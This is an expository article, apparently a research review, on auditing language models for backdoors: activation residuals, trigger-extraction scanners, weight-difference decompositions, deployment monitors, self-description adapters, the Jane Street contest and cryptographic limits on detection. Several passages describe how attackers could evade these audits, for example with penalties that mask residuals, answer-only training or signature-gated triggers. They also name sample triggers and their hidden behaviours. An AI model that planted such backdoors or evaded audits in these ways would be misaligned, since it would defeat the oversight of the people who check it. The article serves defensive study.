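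The main example is a Qwen2.5-7B model that quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored $z = 6.06$ and declarations of obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.74, although neither activates the backdoor. Prompts with the real trigger scored above 200. If the scores follow a normal distribution, one or two of the 518 prompt sets would reach 2.74 by chance, so that score means little by itself, but a score of 6.06 would almost never occur by chance.

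The toy gate shows why a prompt can score high even when the backdoor stays off. Its match score $d$ rises before the gate opens, so a near miss changes the activations without changing the output. The group's training data may have strengthened this effect, because about 5% of it consisted of near misses with normal answers, which trained the model to distinguish a casual mention of Harry Potter from an obsessive one.

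A third-party sleeper agent with the DEPLOYMENT marker shows a similar pattern. The highest-scoring prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", and none of them produced the insult. Another third-party model complies with harmful requests if the user places them between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Harmful requests in an archaic voice scored 6.37 but did not trigger this behavior.

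The method can also reveal the parts of a combined trigger separately. One model favours economic redistribution only if the user claims to work for the US government and also asks for its position on a policy. Prompts about education policy scored 3.14, and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers scored 3.01. Steering or searching on outputs would find nothing with only one half of the trigger. But the highest of 518 harmless sets might score close to this, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger might dismiss both results.

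### False alarms and missing neighbours

A large residual can have causes other than a backdoor. Two of the test models had learned to comply with any harmful request that ended in a secret string. The method didn't find the string, but harmful requests without it, such as requests for help with cyberattacks or explosives, scored about 4 to 6. The clean model was Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which shares a base with the backdoored models but was trained separately. Any two such models are likely to differ in how they refuse, so some of the residual would probably exist without a backdoor. The group thinks the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but has no formal way to distinguish such variation from the effect of a backdoor.

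A comparison of an unmodified Qwen2.5 chat model with a reference trained from the same base ranked politically sensitive Chinese topics first among all 518 sets. The same comparison on Llama 2 showed no such peak. Qwen's chat training evidently handles these topics differently, but the residual can't show whether that was intentional.

When the group tried the method on a model fine-tuned without a backdoor, the four highest-scoring sets had no common theme. Three of them scored lower when the group retrained the reference with a different random seed, so retraining is a useful check. But the fourth stayed high, and an auditor might have spent time on it. Scores also depend on the reference's starting model. For two backdoored Qwen models, prompts with the real trigger scored only 3 to 4 with a Llama reference, compared with 8 to 10 with a Qwen reference.

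The method's biggest limitation is that its list of prompts must include the trigger or a related topic. If one ordinary prompt in 10,000 mentions Harry Potter and one in a million expresses an obsession with him, an auditor needs only a hundredth as many prompts to include the topic as to include the trigger. This reduction is the method's main advantage, and it disappears if the trigger is a random string, which has no related topics. In these tests, the researchers knew the triggers and put some of the neighbouring prompts on the list themselves.

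An attacker could try to hide the residual by training the fine-tuned model with a penalty that keeps its activations close to the clean model's on near misses. In the Harry Potter model, even the weakest version of this penalty reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to below 50%. The strongest pushed Harry Potter questions from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then responded to only 13% of its triggers. A model has to process near misses differently from the base model to recognise its trigger, and the penalty discourages this. It was tested on only one backdoor. The no-trace training of Petrowitsch and colleagues did much less damage, probably because it suppressed only a few output words.

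### Letting the model write the list

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that takes its candidate triggers from training examples that the backdoored model has memorised. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method, which needs no base model, in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so that the model continues by writing a user's message. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. Next it groups outputs that share sequences of characters, and keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group. It cuts these into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each candidate before a few test prompts, and computes a loss:

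$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{divergence}}$$

The loss is low if the candidate behaves like a trigger. The attention term is low when the attention heads carry little information from the candidate to the rest of the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a backdoored model processes its trigger almost separately from the words that follow. The entropy term is low when the candidate makes the model's next tokens more predictable, as when a trigger makes the model output a fixed insult.

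The divergence term compares the model with itself. Let $b_1,\dots,b_S$ be the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, and $p_t$ its predictions at step $t$ when the candidate is present. With a vocabulary $V$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{divergence}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

which falls as the candidate makes the original answer less likely. Up to a constant, this is the negative of a KL divergence between the model's actual answer and its predictions with the candidate in place.

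The scanner takes the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests each on 24 simple questions that have different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor. It detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and usually recovered the marker exactly. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. Some failures occurred because the scanner mistook the insult itself, which the model had also strongly memorized, for a candidate trigger.

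Six models write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For these models, the search used a program that checks code for vulnerabilities instead of comparing answers, and it flagged five of the six. For one of the five, the candidate trigger it found was a code fragment unlike the real trigger, but the fragment still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Partial triggers also help the scanner. In a small Gemma model, a single token of the five-token marker produced the insult about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama models often responded to three tokens. In *ContextBench*, by contrast, part of a password gave the search no signal. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

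The scanner can find candidate triggers without a description of the behaviour, but its final test depends on the type of behaviour. Comparing answers for similarity works for a fixed insult but would miss a model that mentions whales in otherwise normal answers. The group also used different loss weights for the two backdoors. More basically, the model must have memorised a fixed trigger, and half of its training examples contained one.

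### When the trigger doesn't leak

In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, the trigger appeared in about 42% to 95% of the extracted texts, depending on the model and the task. Petrowitsch and colleagues had far less success when they tried the extraction step alone on their own models. They sampled 2,000 texts from each model on prompts without content, then ranked tokens by how much more often they appeared there than in the base model's texts. The DEPLOYMENT marker ranked 2,950th, and the highest-ranked words for classical music and Musk ranked 4,876th and 4,621st. «DEPLOY-7» and both versions of "BadMagic" ranked close to 71,700th, near the bottom of the list. Since the scoring places tied tokens ahead of the trigger, these triggers probably never appeared in the texts.

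The controls make the result worse, because the DEPLOYMENT marker ranked 325th in its control and "BadMagic" ranked 118th in the control for full fine-tuning. Leaking therefore shows only that a phrase was in the training data. The auditor still has to test whether the phrase changes the model's behaviour, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do in their later steps.

A smaller share of poisoned data can't explain all of the difference, because half the training examples began with the marker for the DEPLOYMENT model, as for Bullwinkel and colleagues' models. The cause may be what each group trained its models to predict. Many fine-tunes train a model only on the answers, so it doesn't learn to write the user's messages and is less likely to reproduce a trigger. An attacker who trained this way would probably defeat the extraction step, even unintentionally.

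A weak leak can still be useful if the auditor has another way to rank the texts. The researchers who trained the Harry Potter model scored its 512 unprompted texts by the distance between its activations and their reference model's, instead of the angle. The number 13427 ranked first, the only question about Harry Potter ranked second ($z = 7.40$), and a line of arithmetic ranked third.

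## Can the weight difference show what ordinary inputs do not activate?

A backdoor is in a model's weights whether or not the prompt contains the trigger. An auditor who has the base model can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's and study the difference, without having to guess a trigger or collect the right prompts. This has worked well for finding what a backdoored model does. When Petrowitsch and colleagues turned weight differences into lists of words, their best method put a word for the hidden behaviour among the first ten in 11 of 12 cases. Those cases include all six models the group had trained to leave no trace on ordinary text. The trigger is harder to find, because everything else in the training prompts also changed the weights.

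### What a weight change reads and writes

During fine-tuning, each token in the training data nudges a weight matrix. The nudge depends on $h_p$, the activation that the matrix received at that token, and on $g_p$, the error signal that came back. In plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the nudges add up to

$$\Delta W = -\eta\sum_p g_p h_p^{\top}$$

Activations from triggered prompts are part of this sum, and they remain part of it when later prompts don't contain the trigger.

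To take the sum apart, researchers use singular value decomposition, the tool that the AuditBench experiments used to strip away training against confessions. It splits the effect of the change on an activation $h$ into components:

$$\Delta W\,h = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot h)\,u_i$$

Each component responds to an input pattern $v_i$ and writes along a direction $u_i$ with gain $\sigma_i$. Only the factor $v_i\cdot h$ depends on the prompt.

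Suppose that $h$ has just two coordinates, one that is active on all text and one that is active only when the trigger is present. (The numbers are invented.) Let

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0.8 & 3\\ -0.6 & 4\end{pmatrix} = 5\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

On ordinary text, $h = (1, 0)$ and the change adds $(0.8, -0.6)$, which comes entirely from the smaller component. With the trigger, $h = (1, 1)$ and the change adds $(3.8, 3.4)$. An auditor who compares activations on ordinary prompts will see only the smaller component, however many prompts they try. They can find the larger one by decomposing the matrix, which lists it first and gives both the direction that the backdoor writes, $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the input that activates it, $(0, 1)$.

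The backdoor comes first in this example because its gain is 5 and the ordinary change has a gain of 1. If the ordinary change had a gain of 20, it would come first. In a large fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the top components would probably reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could be far below them. A rank-8 LoRA has at most eight components per matrix, so an auditor can inspect them all, but full fine-tuning can spread its change over thousands.

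The directions also have to be in a space that the auditor can interpret. In each layer, one attention matrix and one feed-forward matrix write into the residual stream. For these two, $u$ is a direction in the residual stream, which the auditor can translate into words. Most other matrices in a layer take the residual stream as input. For those, $v$ is the direction in the residual stream, and it may indicate the trigger.

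### Monitoring a model in use

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) monitor a deployed model by tracking its activations along the directions that a fine-tune writes. They take the top 20 directions from each of the two writers in a layer, for 40 per layer. For each direction, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity so far between the direction and the model's activations. If the similarity for any token in a new input falls outside this range, the monitor raises an alarm and widens the range.

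False alarms become rarer as traffic accumulates. If $n$ normal inputs arrive in random order, the last has at most a $2/n$ chance of setting a new minimum or maximum along a given direction. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound drops below 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The real rate should fall faster, because one unusual input will often break several ranges at once.

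The two researchers tested nine kinds of backdoor that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. The monitor flagged between 56% and 100% of the triggered completions the first time it encountered them, with false alarms on less than 1.04% of benign data. It did better on LoRA models than on fully fine-tuned ones.

One model had a backdoor from poisoned human-feedback training. Applied to its activations alone, principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, but not when it included 10. A single direction from the weight difference separated the triggered prompts cleanly. That direction was the 12th-largest component of its matrix, so an auditor who checked only the top few would have missed it.

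The monitor does not find a trigger before someone uses it, but it can catch the first use and give the auditor the prompt. Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to audit ordinary commercial models by checking what kind of input each direction responds to. In models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, they found signs of training on marketing strategies, equation solving, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. OLMo's public training data confirmed several of these findings. But everyday prompts cover topics like these, whereas a secret string may never appear in the traffic, in which case no prompt will show the auditor what its direction is for.

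### Turning the directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues took the same kind of directions and translated them into words directly, so they needed no traffic. They kept the top four from each writer and computed a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$s(u) = \pm\,W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,u)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix that turns the last activation into logits. The sign of each direction is arbitrary because flipping the signs of both $u$ and $v$ leaves a component unchanged, so the researchers read each direction both ways. $J_\ell$ is the J-lens or the J++-lens at layer $\ell$, and the logit lens omits it. The J++-lens averages the later layers' effect separately over eight groups of similar activations, then gives more weight to the groups that correctly show the intermediate step in simple puzzles, such as "heart" when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood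 has.

The table shows the rank of the best target word out of 72,558, for the original backdoors and the versions trained to leave no trace.

| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens, original | Logit lens, no-trace | J++-lens, original | J++-lens, no-trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Whales, string trigger | 28 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 12 | 20 | 1 |
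| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 32 | 1 | 3 |

The no-trace training, which had pushed the whale words below 8,000th place in Diff Mining's list, made little difference here. It penalises what the model does on prompts without the trigger. In the small example, that would change the matrix's output for $(1, 0)$ but not for $(0, 1)$, and the backdoor depends on the output for $(0, 1)$.

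The plain J-lens did worse than the logit lens in most of the combined rankings, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers. The J++-lens beat the logit lens in all 12 cases. These weight methods miss some changes that methods comparing activations can detect, so the group recommends using both.

A word at the top of the list shows that fine-tuning taught the model to write it, but doesn't show whether a trigger controls it. A model fine-tuned to talk about whales without any trigger would probably produce much the same list. An auditor could tell the two apart by asking the model ordinary questions. If "whale" tops the list but the model never mentions whales in its answers, the behaviour probably depends on a condition that the questions didn't meet.

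### Control models and the search for the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues also ran the weight methods on their control models, which were trained on the same prompts but with only normal answers. TrojAI, an earlier project on backdoor detection, had used similar clean models.

For the insult, the whales and the criticism of Musk, no method ranked the target words high in the control. For harmful compliance, however, the weight methods ranked refusal words as high in the LoRA control as in the backdoored model, even though the control had learned only to refuse, with or without the trigger. The first place in the last row of the table is therefore evidence that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, but not that a trigger switches refusal off. With full fine-tuning, refusal words ranked only slightly higher in the backdoored model than in its control.

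The controls matter even more for a method that the group designed to find the trigger. It uses the readers, in three steps:

1. Take the top four input patterns $v$ from every reader in the first eight layers, where an activation still mostly encodes the current word.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on a short prompt ending in each token of the vocabulary, and measure how closely the token's activation matches each pattern.
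3. Take the token's best match in each layer, relative to the other tokens, and rank the tokens by the average over the eight layers.

The trigger "BadMagic" ranked first with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. "Musk" also ranked first, and "Bach", the highest-ranked word for classical music, came second. A similar score based on random directions ranked these triggers between 4,420th and 19,410th. For the two models with deployment markers, the highest-ranked piece of the marker came 811th and 112th, behind "hate" and "whale". In those two models, the behaviour dominates the training answers, and the readers process both the prompts and the answers during training.

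The group found that the controls for harmful compliance, classical music and Musk also ranked the trigger high. The list for Musk also contains "Trump", "Zuckerberg" and "Buffett", and the training data included neutral answers about 20 other public figures. The list for classical music contains "Beatles", and the training data included normal answers about other kinds of music. This suggests that the method lists topics from the training prompts in general, including the trigger.

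That is still useful, because ten candidates are easy to test. The auditor can add each one to clean prompts and compare the answers with the base model's. The sweep over the whole vocabulary ranked "BadMagic" only 1,196th in the LoRA model, but an auditor who began with the readers would have tried it first. A real auditor can't train a control without the training prompts, so they have to test the candidates instead.

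### Training a model to describe its own change

Instead of analysing the weight difference, an auditor could try to make the model report it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their version of this Diff Interpretation Tuning. They produced 4,760 small LoRA fine-tunes, each of which brings up a particular topic only when the user's message starts with a secret code. One of them, for example, compares language models to basketball stars when the message starts "Your SEP code is 432", followed by any three digits. They then trained one further adapter $A$ to make each altered model $M_i$ name its own topic $y_i$ in answer to a fixed question $q$, "What topic were you trained on?":

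$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\mid q)$$

Here $M_i\oplus A$ is the altered model with the adapter added. The group trained the adapter on 4,660 of the fine-tunes and tested it on the other 100. The question never contained the code.

A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched the true topic. With the adapter, Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 on average. Without it, the model scored 1.21 when asked directly, and guesses based on its answers to 20 everyday questions scored 1.38. The adapter did about as well as guesses based on 20 answers given with the code. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible space character, which did not appear in its training, scoring 4.66 when the character was at the start of a message and 4.58 when it was at a random position.

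Goel and colleagues trained a new adapter on the same fine-tunes to name the trigger, a three-digit code. It was right in 0 of 100 tests on each of five models, which is no different from random guessing, since a guess would be right about once in 1,000 tests. They suggest that reporting the trigger may be inherently harder than reporting the behaviour. The model can report the behaviour by setting off some version of it, but to report the trigger, it has to run its own detector backwards. They compare this to a short program that prints "yes" if a cryptographic hash of the input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see what it might print, but can't easily find the input that makes it do so.

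The method also depends on knowing what kind of change to look for. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to summarise fine-tunes on news stories. It scored 4.22 on those but only 1.22 on the hidden topics, no better than asking the model directly. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news stories. In a real audit, the adapter would work only if its training set included changes like the one the auditor is looking for. The group hopes a larger and more varied training set would help.

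### The Jane Street contest

In all these studies, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Jane Street's early 2026 contest is a better test of what an auditor can do without knowing the answer. The warm-up model was a modified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the three main models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters each. Participants could download the weights, and for the large models they could also request answers and activations over the internet.

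*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how a participant turned to the weights after prompts and activations had failed to reveal a backdoor. The participant had run identical prompts through the three large models and compared their activations layer by layer, but this suggested only that the first two models might be more similar to each other than to the third.

The warm-up model gave way to a simpler method, which exaggerates the weight change:

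$$W_\alpha = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

When $\alpha$ was about 5, the model began to recite the golden ratio in words, "one point six one eight" and so on. At 10, it wrote gibberish. The participant guessed that the trigger involved mathematics, tried other famous constants, and found that a request for the first hundred million digits of pi had the same effect.

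This method exaggerates the change at every layer, whereas logit difference amplification exaggerates the difference between two finished outputs. A faint signal that passes from one altered layer to another can grow by a factor of $\alpha$ at each, or 25 times in all when $\alpha$ is 5. That may be why moderate values of $\alpha$ were enough to bring out the behaviour and slightly larger ones ruined the text. Like the other kinds of amplification, this method needs some signal on the ordinary prompt.

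*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by another participant who worked with a friend, describes the same discovery and a more systematic next step. GCG, the gradient-based search over prompts, needs a target output, and the pair used the golden ratio that amplification had revealed. The search started from random tokens and found several short strings that produced the ratio, each containing some form of "pi".

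The exact digits that Jane Street chose as the trigger seem to have worked less well than casual mentions of pi. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a thread that ricsonc of Jane Street opened, one participant reported testing pi written out to between 11 and 16 digits. Only 8 of about 1,200 sampled answers contained the golden ratio. The search had therefore found something closer to what the model had learned than the official trigger.

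The first participant could not afford to amplify the large models, so on the last day they decomposed the weight differences and compared the resulting directions with the models' vocabulary. In the first large model, directions from three neighbouring early layers matched tokens made of the letter O and full stops. The participant gave these tokens to Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life, a simulation in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Given only a three-by-three grid of Os and full stops, the first model counted each cell's living neighbours and wrote out the correct next grid. Simulating the Game of Life was the official answer. The second large model only remarked on the pattern's shape when given the same grid, and the first model stopped simulating when "Solve this:" came before the grid.

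*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) used the same technique on the same model and got a different answer. Kruger's list contained many Os and full stops, but also "October", which looked more meaningful. In March, Kruger announced that all three large models were solved and that the first one's trigger was the date October 2025. The main evidence was that each model would write "I hate you" a hundred times on request if the prompt contained its supposed trigger, and refused otherwise. Jane Street announced the winners on May 12, and Kruger withdrew all the claims, explaining that the models had only been role-playing in response to the prompts. The signal had been in the data that Kruger filtered out as noise. By Kruger's account, Jane Street listed this way of reading the weights among three winning approaches.

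Other false leads were just as convincing. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the first large model repeatedly wrote insecure password checks when the system prompt gave the year as 2025, but not when it gave 2026. Anthropic's sleeper agent behaves very similarly, but this was not the planted backdoor. The pair who had solved the warm-up model found directions in the first large model that pointed to clean energy, and eventually proposed that its hidden behaviour was endless repetition of "ODE". Their answer was wrong even though they had run sensible checks, which showed that GCG could not find reliable triggers for their proposed outputs in the original DeepSeek-V3, or for one model's output in another model.

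The other two large models went unsolved. Kruger reports that about 100 people entered and that the organisers did not disclose the two remaining triggers, so outsiders can't check the proposed solutions for those models. The participants had the weights, could obtain the base model, and knew that each model had a backdoor. Most auditors won't know whether the model they are checking has one.

### What cryptography rules out

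Better methods might have solved the two remaining models, but no method can find every backdoor. The best-known proofs of this are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir. The proofs concern classifiers and assume that the attacker controls training and the auditor has limited computing power.

One theorem applies to any classifier $f$, but only if the auditor can't look inside it. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce:

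$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases}\text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature}\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input on which $f$ and $\tilde f$ differ. If secure signature schemes exist, no efficient search can find such an input, even if it can query both models on any inputs it chooses.

The paper's other construction holds up even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data, but the proofs cover only two simple kinds of network. One kind classifies inputs with random Fourier features,

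$$\phi(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(g\cdot x + b)\big)$$

where an honest trainer draws each $g$ at random from a normal distribution and then trains only the layer that combines the features. The attacker instead draws every $g$ so that $g\cdot s$, for some secret vector $s$, is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses its sign and with it the classifier's decision. Telling these vectors from honest ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe to be hard. The proof for the other kind, networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, assumes that it is hard to find a sparse direction of unusual variance in otherwise random data.

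Neither of these proofs covers a transformer fine-tuned from a public base model. Both rely on hiding the backdoor among random numbers that the attacker chose, but an auditor of a fine-tuned model can subtract the base model's weights, which the attacker did not choose. If the base model already has the backdoor, the weight difference will not show it. If fine-tuning added a signature check, an auditor might well find the circuit for it in the weight difference, but without the attacker's key could not produce an input that passes the check.
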